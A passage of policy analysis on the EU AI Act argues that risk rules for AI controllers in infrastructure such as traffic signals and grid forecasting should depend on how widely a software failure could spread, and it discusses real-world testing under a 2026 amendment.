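This calculation favours rules that depend on how far an error could spread, with little paperwork for controllers whose effects stay local. The AI Act's categories only partly follow that principle. They cover a single adjustable traffic signal but may leave out a forecast that influences an entire grid. A better test would be based on how many machines run the same software, what they would all do if it failed, and whether the surrounding system could withstand that. An operator could determine the first two from its own records, but the third requires data from the grid company, the city and the emergency services, so a regulator would have to collect it. Existing rules also allow some trials before full approval. The 2026 amendment widens the conditions under which companies can test high-risk AI in real use. This should reduce the harm from waiting if the trials start with a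 few machines and a fallback large enough for all of them.
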